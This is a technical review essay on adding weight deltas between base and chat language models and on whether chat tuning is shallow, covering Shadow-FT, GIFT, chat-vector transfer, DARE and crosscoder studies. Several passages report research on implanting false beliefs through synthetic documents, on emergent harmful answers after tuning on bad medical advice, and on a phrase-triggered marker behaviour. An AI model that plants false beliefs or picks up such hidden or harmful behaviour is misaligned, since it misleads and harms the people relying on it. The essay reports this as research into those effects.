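### Training the base model to update the chat model

Developers can also work in the other direction, training the base model on new material and adding the resulting delta to the existing chat model. The sum is the same, but here the purpose is to avoid fine-tuning the chat model directly. Direct fine-tuning can damage it, perhaps because training lowers the loss partly by undoing some of the chat tuning, which a base model doesn't have.

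Wu and colleagues call this approach Shadow-FT. They trained models on 2,000 instruction examples and averaged the results over 19 benchmarks in maths, code and general knowledge. Direct fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 4B's average from 68.0 to 65.7, while Shadow-FT raised it to 69.4. For Qwen3 14B, direct fine-tuning lowered the average from 74.6 to 73.4, while Shadow-FT raised it to 75.9. The advantage was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 56.0 with direct fine-tuning and 56.2 with Shadow-FT.

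It doesn't always help. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained four models on 2,000 maths solutions and compared several methods. Their own method also trains the base model but first asks the chat model how probable it finds each token of the example answer. This probability, qₜ, becomes the token's weight in the loss:

loss = −Σ qₜ · log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Tokens that the chat model finds unlikely therefore have little influence on the delta. These are the average scores on five maths tests:

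| Chat model | Untouched | Fine-tuned directly | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |

Shadow-FT made Qwen2.5, the strongest of the four models, worse. When Ruan and colleagues used the base model's own probabilities as the weights, Qwen2.5 scored 41.0, so most of GIFT's advantage over Shadow-FT on this model comes from ignoring unlikely tokens, whichever model's probabilities are used. Using the chat model's probabilities adds another two points. The researchers sampled answers with a lot of randomness, which they say amplifies the damage from direct fine-tuning.

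In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used the same addition to change what a chat model believes. They trained models on synthetic documents that present a false claim as fact or describe an AI system with some unusual behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a LoRA on the documents at each of four points in OLMo 3 32B's training (before chat tuning, after SFT, after DPO and at the end) and added each LoRA separately to the final chat model. They measured how decisive each resulting model's preferences between pairs of options were. The chat model scored 61.3 without a LoRA and 63.4 with the earliest one. With the other three, it scored between 31.9 and 44.2.

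The LoRA trained furthest from the final model did the least damage, but it also had a weaker effect. It scored 42.4 out of 100 for the target behaviour, compared with 57.0 for the LoRA trained on the final model. The weaker effect could explain some of the reduced damage, but probably not all of it. In a separate test with false facts on Qwen3 14B, Nutter and colleagues compared models with similar levels of belief in the claims. The model with the base-trained delta had much more decisive preferences, at 60.1 compared with 33.1. The method also reduced the damage in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-weight model, though they tested only one behaviour with one training run.

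Updates trained on conversations needed more strength. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Training the chat model directly led to such answers 15.0% of the time. Training the base model and adding the delta led to them only 0.13% of the time at normal strength, but 15.8% of the time at three times that strength. The behaviour had transferred, but too weakly to show at normal strength. They saw this weak transfer only with chat-format data.

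One of their experiments compares the addition with the training it is meant to replace. They trained the base version of Qwen3 14B on the synthetic documents and then chat-tuned it. Separately, they added the delta from the documents to a chat model that had received the same tuning without them. The first model scored 92% on GSM8K and the second 65%. Even when two deltas add fairly well, chat tuning may produce a different delta after further pretraining than it would without it, and no choice of scale can fully correct for that.

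### Models without a common ancestor

Two models with the same architecture can compute the same function even if their internal units are in a different order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's outputs, but a delta made for the first unit will now change the second. Separately pretrained models differ in this way and many others, so researchers have to work out which directions in one model correspond to which in the other before moving a delta between them.

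Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, show the problem with two image models of the same size but different pretraining data. The models grouped images in similar ways internally, but their raw activations (the lists of numbers inside the network) had very low cosine similarity. To line them up, the researchers run the same small set of examples, around 100, through both models. They collect the inputs to each layer as the rows of two matrices, X_A and X_B, and look for the rotation R that brings X_A·R closest to X_B. This is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

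R = UVᵀ, where X_Aᵀ·X_B = UΣVᵀ

A second rotation aligns the gradients at each layer's output. Both are needed because, under plain gradient descent, a weight delta is a sum of products of output gradients and inputs. The translated delta is then

ΔW_B = R_outᵀ · ΔW_A · R_in

The formula also works when the second model is wider than the first. Most language models are trained with Adam, whose rescaled steps don't have exactly this product form, so the argument is only approximate for them.

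Other methods align less. TransFusion reorders the units to match, which requires models of the same width. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) keeps only the entries of a delta that have the same sign as the update the target model's gradients would produce. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) matches the delta's effect on activations, so the models can differ in width. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) rotates deltas between image models and reports better results for a few selected matrices than for all the weights.

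The sign-masking paper acknowledges that a large gap remains between a transported delta and real fine-tuning, and Son and colleagues claim to narrow that gap substantially but not close it. These methods also aim to move the update for only a single task. Moving a complete chat vector between unrelated language models would be considerably harder, especially if they tokenize text differently.

### What predicts success

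The best-supported condition for the addition to work is that the two models share an ancestor. All the successful chat vectors described here were transferred between related models. Transfer between unrelated models needs an alignment step and still performs worse than fine-tuning. But shared ancestry isn't enough, since M0 is a direct ancestor of the finished OLMo 2 and its chat vector was useless there.

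The architecture has to match, but matching vocabularies seem less essential, since the chat vector worked on Breeze 7B despite its added tokens. But one model is weak evidence about vocabularies in general.

The amount of further training clearly matters, but nobody yet knows how much is too much. The vector still worked after 1 billion tokens of news and 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese, but it failed across long stretches of pretraining in the OLMo experiments. These studies differ in model, data and learning rate, so a token count is a poor guide. A better test would be to continue pretraining one model, measure how far its weights have moved at regular intervals, and add the same chat vector each time until it stops working.

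The best strength varies a lot. Cao and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 for the Llama 3 vector, and performance changed little, usually peaking near 1. But half strength ruined Chinese-LLaMA's answers, and in Ruan and colleagues' maths tests, mixing the chat and maths deltas, each at half strength, gave lower scores than the untouched chat model for all four models. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tests nine strengths from 0 to 1 on a range of open models, using each model's own base. Trying another strength requires no training, so developers can choose one by testing the merged model on prompts in the new language, including some that it should refuse.

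## Do these facts show that chat tuning is shallow?

Chat tuning may well be shallow in some respects, but a small, compressible or transferable delta doesn't prove it, because tuning that teaches maths or reasoning often leaves a delta with the same properties. Experiments that try to turn a base model into an assistant with as little tuning as possible give better evidence. They suggest that the base model could already do much of what a chat model does. Comparisons of the two models' internal activity mostly support this, although they also find features that only the chat model seems to have.

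### Four meanings of "shallow"

People who call tuning shallow may mean that it barely changes the weights. They may mean that it adds little information, so that someone with the base model could recreate the tuned behaviour from a short file. They may also mean that the model still processes text in much the same way internally, or that it has gained no new abilities.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Randomly reordering the units in every layer, along with their weights, changes nearly every entry in the matrices but not the model's outputs, and a random seed of a few bytes is enough to reproduce the change. A model could also learn a new method for problems it could already solve, which would change its internal processing without adding an ability. And a little training can teach something entirely new. For example, Cao and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 about "Dr.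 Fantasy", whom they had invented, so the model can't have known about him already.

Measurements of the delta directly show only how far the weights moved, which is typically a few percent. The superficial alignment hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities, so inferring it from the size of the delta takes a further argument.

### Deleting weights and deleting changes

Yu and colleagues make the most explicit case that chat tuning is shallow. Most of their models still worked after DARE removed 90% of the delta, but removing just 10% of the tuned weights themselves, base and delta together, badly damaged the models. WizardLM 13B's score on AlpacaEval fell from 67.2 to 8.6, and WizardCoder 13B's score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 55.4 to 0.2. They conclude that the knowledge is in the pretrained model and that SFT unlocks abilities instead of introducing them.

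The experiment shows that the tuned model depends on its base weights. But it also depends on the delta, since deleting the whole delta restores the base model. If losing a behaviour after a deletion showed where the behaviour came from, then deleting the delta would show that it came from tuning.

Deleting 10% of the weights also causes much larger errors than deleting 90% of the delta. By the variance formula for DARE, the first deletion gives a typical error of a third of a weight's size, or about 0.0033 for a weight of 0.01. The changes in WizardCoder are usually smaller than 0.0002, so the second gives a typical error of at most about 0.0006. Much of the contrast may therefore only reflect how small the delta is compared with the weights.

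The delta still works after 90% of it is deleted, which shows that it is redundant, but redundant information can still be new. If you write a friend's new phone number on a hundred slips of paper and lose ninety, you still have the number. To find out whether tuning only unlocks an ability, we need to know what the base model can do without tuning.

### Other kinds of tuning leave similar deltas

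Deletability does not seem to be a sign of shallow tuning, because deeper kinds of tuning show it too. DARE works on maths models as well as general ones. WizardMath 13B and WizardLM 13B both come from Llama 2 13B, and both tolerate a lot of deletion, but Yu and colleagues report GSM8K scores of 64.2 for WizardMath and only 2.2 for WizardLM. Some of that gap may come from how the models present their answers, but a deletable delta can evidently make a large difference to how well a model does maths.

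SFT may also have unlocked maths that the base model already knew, but deletability alone doesn't show this. The argument requires a comparison with tuning that clearly did add something.

Extending a model's context to handle much longer texts is a better candidate, because models usually fail on texts far beyond the length they were trained for. BitDelta also works on the delta from that kind of tuning. But it almost eliminated a very shallow behaviour, the marker sentence that Liu, Sun and colleagues had taught Llama 2 7B Chat to produce in response to a certain phrase. How well a behaviour survives compression is therefore weak evidence of how deep it is.

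The RL that taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason left most of its stored weights unchanged, while SFT on conversations usually changes nearly all of them. If changing fewer weights meant shallower tuning, learning to reason would be shallower than learning to chat, which is the wrong way round. Morris and colleagues' success with only 13 trained parameters was also in maths.

A useful control would be to train a model on invented facts, as Cao and colleagues did, then delete part of the resulting delta and compress the rest. If the model could still reproduce the facts, unlocking existing knowledge could not explain the result.

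### What transfer shows

Chat vectors can carry instruction following into a further pretrained model. This transfer alone does not show that chat tuning is shallow, because deltas from reasoning training also transfer.

Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, took the difference between s1-32B, which learned to reason by SFT on 1,000 examples, and the Qwen 32B model they treated as its starting point. They added this to EZO, a Japanese model with the same architecture. These are the numbers of correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard maths competition for high-school students:

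| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO + vector at a quarter strength | 6 | 8 |
| EZO + vector at half strength | 7 | 13 |
| EZO + vector at three-quarter strength | 10 | 15 |
| EZO + full vector | 10 | 16 |
| s1-32B, the source of the vector | 9 | 14 |

The merged model does about as well as s1-32B, but the evidence is weak. Each score comes from one run. If we treat the runs as independent, the improvement from the full vector is just under two standard errors in Japanese and about two and a half in English. The grading was also lenient, since a response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and long chains of reasoning contain many such numbers. The vector could have raised the score partly by making the responses longer.

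If the result holds up, either learning to reason was shallow too, or a change can transfer without being shallow. The mathematics supports the second explanation. The addition works when the interaction between the two changes is small, and a small interaction doesn't show how deep either change is. For example, if a model's output were a + b, adding 100 to a would have the same effect whatever further training did to b, so even an enormous change would transfer perfectly.

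The merged Basque model is also the same whichever delta one adds last, so if its success showed that chat tuning was shallow, it would equally show that learning Basque was shallow. Failed transfers don't show that chat tuning is deep either, since the target model may not be capable enough to use the delta.

### How short a program is enough

A better way to find out how much information tuning adds is to look for the least information needed to reach a given score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this by estimating task complexity, the length of the shortest program that brings a model to that score. They tried programs built from prompts, stored training examples and small LoRA weights.

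The programs store prompts and examples compressed with arithmetic coding. This uses the model's own predictions, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a predictable one takes almost none. Python and its machine-learning libraries don't count towards the length.

Some of the programs are very short. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own, but a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. At these lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts, which change no weights, so the underlying ability must already have been in the model.

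The same approach explains why compressing the delta is a poor way to measure information. Anyone who has the base model, the training data and the training code can recreate the delta. The paper puts its largest dataset at about 30 million bits. Storing one bit for each of the 3 billion weights in SmolLM3, its smallest model, takes a hundred times as many. These numbers imply that one-bit results overstate the information added by fine-tuning, although the paper says they "understate" it. A delta that changes every weight may therefore contain very little information. Even if the deltas of newer models are hard to compress, their tuning wasn't necessarily deeper.

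Other researchers had objected that a few examples don't bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues responded by including the target score in the definition, so tuning can be shallow up to one score but not beyond it. A 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. Under this definition, the hypothesis is no longer simply true or false. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for tuning to count as superficial.

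Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection. They trained only a model's output layer, found that this wasn't enough for GSM8K, and concluded that learning to reason isn't superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that this method produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they saw no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single layer can extract.

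Their own results also contain evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The pretrained SmolLM3 scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval, while the post-trained version reached 82.8% and 70.5%. Better programs might close that gap, but so far nobody has shown that the pretrained model can do as well. Program size is weaker evidence. The pretrained model reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. This is an upper bound on the size needed, and probably a very loose one, because a program that stored the data and repeated the training might do as well with a few megabytes.

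Post-training also makes good performance much easier to reach. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, the shortest programs that reached its best scores took about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. For the post-trained version, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. The researchers interpret this as post-training making what the model had already learned easier to access. But post-training included the training data for both benchmarks, so the weights may already have contained some of the information a program would otherwise have needed.

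Even a very short program can't prove that tuning adds no abilities, because task complexity doesn't limit how long the program may run. The rules of chess fit in a few kilobytes, and a program that starts from them can learn to beat every human by playing against itself. Hardly anyone would say the program could play chess before that training. A prompt that works immediately is much stronger evidence that tuning adds no abilities than a short program that does a lot of training.

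### An assistant made by adding vectors

A prompt isn't the only way to make a base model act like an assistant without changing its weights. In *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a developer froze Qwen3-4B-Base and added a trained vector to its activations in each layer:

h → h + v

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer, and v is the same for every token and every prompt. One vector for each of the 36 layers came to about 92,000 trained numbers, and three per layer came to about 276,000. The training data was 100 to 20,000 conversations from Tulu 3's SFT dataset.

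The developer then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, grade the results on 25 tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether the model ended its turns properly. The best versions came close to the official chat model. They fell short mostly at ending turns, sometimes continuing on to write the user's next message. One version, trained on 1,250 conversations and with its vectors scaled up by 50%, typically lasted six to eight exchanges before this happened, but failed sooner when the user kept making similar requests.

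This simple change works even though the vectors can't by themselves distinguish between requests, so the existing weights have to do everything that depends on the question. This supports the idea that the base model already contained something like an assistant that the vectors only had to switch on. The pretraining data of a base model from 2025 probably includes many chatbot conversations, so the same experiment might fail on an older model.

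The post describes one person's informal experiment, and its author advises treating the scores with caution. Two of the eleven training runs produced gibberish. The tests were simple, and the grading didn't cover refusals or hard reasoning. The author also found that the vectors were much smaller than the models' ordinary activations, and suggests that they work by a very different mechanism from post-training. So the experiment shows that a small change can produce an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the change made by post-training is also small.

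### Do the two models use the same features?

To see what post-training does change, researchers compare the activations of base and chat models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

For any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. The directions are called features or latents, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style. If an autoencoder trained on the base model also works on the chat model, the two models probably represent text in much the same way.

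An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works on the chat version too, as Anthropic researchers noted in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. In Mistral 7B, it can replace one trained on the chat model with almost no effect on how well the model predicts ordinary text. However, the autoencoders fail on unusually large activations, which make up under 1% of the total, and they work less well on instructions and answers than on ordinary text, even when they were trained on the chat model. They also don't transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differ unusually much. A large enough change in the weights may therefore go with a real change in how the model represents text, although one model is weak evidence for that.

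Good transfer shows that the two models share most of their features, but it could miss a few important new ones. To look for those, the Anthropic researchers trained a crosscoder, a kind of autoencoder that works on both models at once:

h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(chat)

Each feature has the same strength fⱼ in both models but a separate direction vector in each. If its vector in the base model shrinks to zero, only the chat model seems to use it. Comparing Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the researchers found between four and five thousand features specific to each model, out of a million. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models. But for a few thousand, the two directions were weakly or negatively correlated, which may mean the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The researchers call these results very preliminary and say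 they couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

Many such features may not be specific to one model at all. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain, the original training method penalizes

Σ fⱼ·(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

If the base model uses a feature only weakly, this penalty can push the feature's direction in that model to zero. The penalty also doesn't distinguish one shared feature from a pair of features, one for each model, that represent the same concept. The researchers therefore tried BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active at once, so that a pair uses two of the available places while a shared feature uses one.

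They also checked each apparently new feature by measuring how well it explains the activations of both models. The ratio of the two measurements is near 0 if only the tuned model uses the feature and near 1 if both use it equally. In this table, a false feature is one with a ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | New features, original method | Of which false | New features, BatchTopK | Of which false |
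|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With BatchTopK, fewer than 0.2% of the 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B belong only to the chat model, which looks like strong support for shallowness. But the table also shows that chat tuning produced new features while the medical and reasoning training produced none, the opposite of what the unlocking argument might lead us to expect. The reasoning comparison started from a model that could already reason, so it doesn't show that learning to reason requires no new features. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares a base model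 with a reasoning model and reports features specific to the reasoning model. Some of them make the word "wait" less likely, and strengthening or weakening features of this kind can make the model restart its reasoning or finish it.

### Small in number, but not in effect

Gemma 2 2B has few new features, but many of them are obviously related to being an assistant. One activates when a user asks about the model's own feelings or experiences, another when the user states something false, and several on different kinds of requests that the model might refuse.

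Minder and colleagues tested whether such features matter by taking activations from the middle of the base model, adding the contributions of selected features, and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. They took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half by how specific they looked. Near the start of a response, adding the more specific half, about 2% of all the features, reduced the gap by 50%, while adding the less specific half reduced it by only 6%.

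Where the chat and base models differ could be evidence that tuning is shallow. The difference was more than three times as large over the first few tokens of a response as over the whole response. About 40% of the chat-only features mainly respond to the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens alone, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the features. Perhaps tuning mostly teaches the model to recognize that it is in a conversation and to start its answer the right way, and the rest of the answer relies on abilities the base model already had.

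But adding all the crosscoder's features closed only 59% of the gap over the full response, compared with 78% near the start. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct made at least as much difference over the full response as all its features together. The test also covers only the middle layer of a small model, and it can't detect changes in the upper layers because the chat model's own upper layers process the result.

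BatchTopK may also find too few new features. It has a limited number of places for features, so it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a new one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a test on ten models tuned to have narrow behaviours. BatchTopK found a relevant feature in five of them at one setting and four at another, while the paper's own method, which reserves room for differences between the models, found one in all ten. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reports that setting aside features for each model helps to isolate those that only one model uses. A count of zero new features for medical or reasoning training is therefore not good evidence that the training added none.

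Counting features also has problems. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things, so one new feature needn't correspond to one new concept. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that some of what tuning teaches may not correspond to separate features at all. For example, a strategy for choosing the next step in a long chain of reasoning coordinates many mechanisms that may already exist. The paper instead tries to rebuild the tuned model's behaviour from understandable parts and measures how much of its performance this recovers. This method fits the title's claim that tuning teaches a model when to use reasoning abilities it already has, which would make tuning shallow in one sense.

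A feature found only in the chat model may still rely on knowledge and abilities that the base model already had. To notice that a user has said something false, a model needs to know the truth, which it probably learned in pretraining, and to keep track of what the user said. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat tuning from an existing one that the model now uses in different situations. Researchers could investigate this by training a simple classifier to detect the same false statements from the base model's activations. If the classifier succeeded, the base model would already have had the information, and tuning would have taught the model to act on it.
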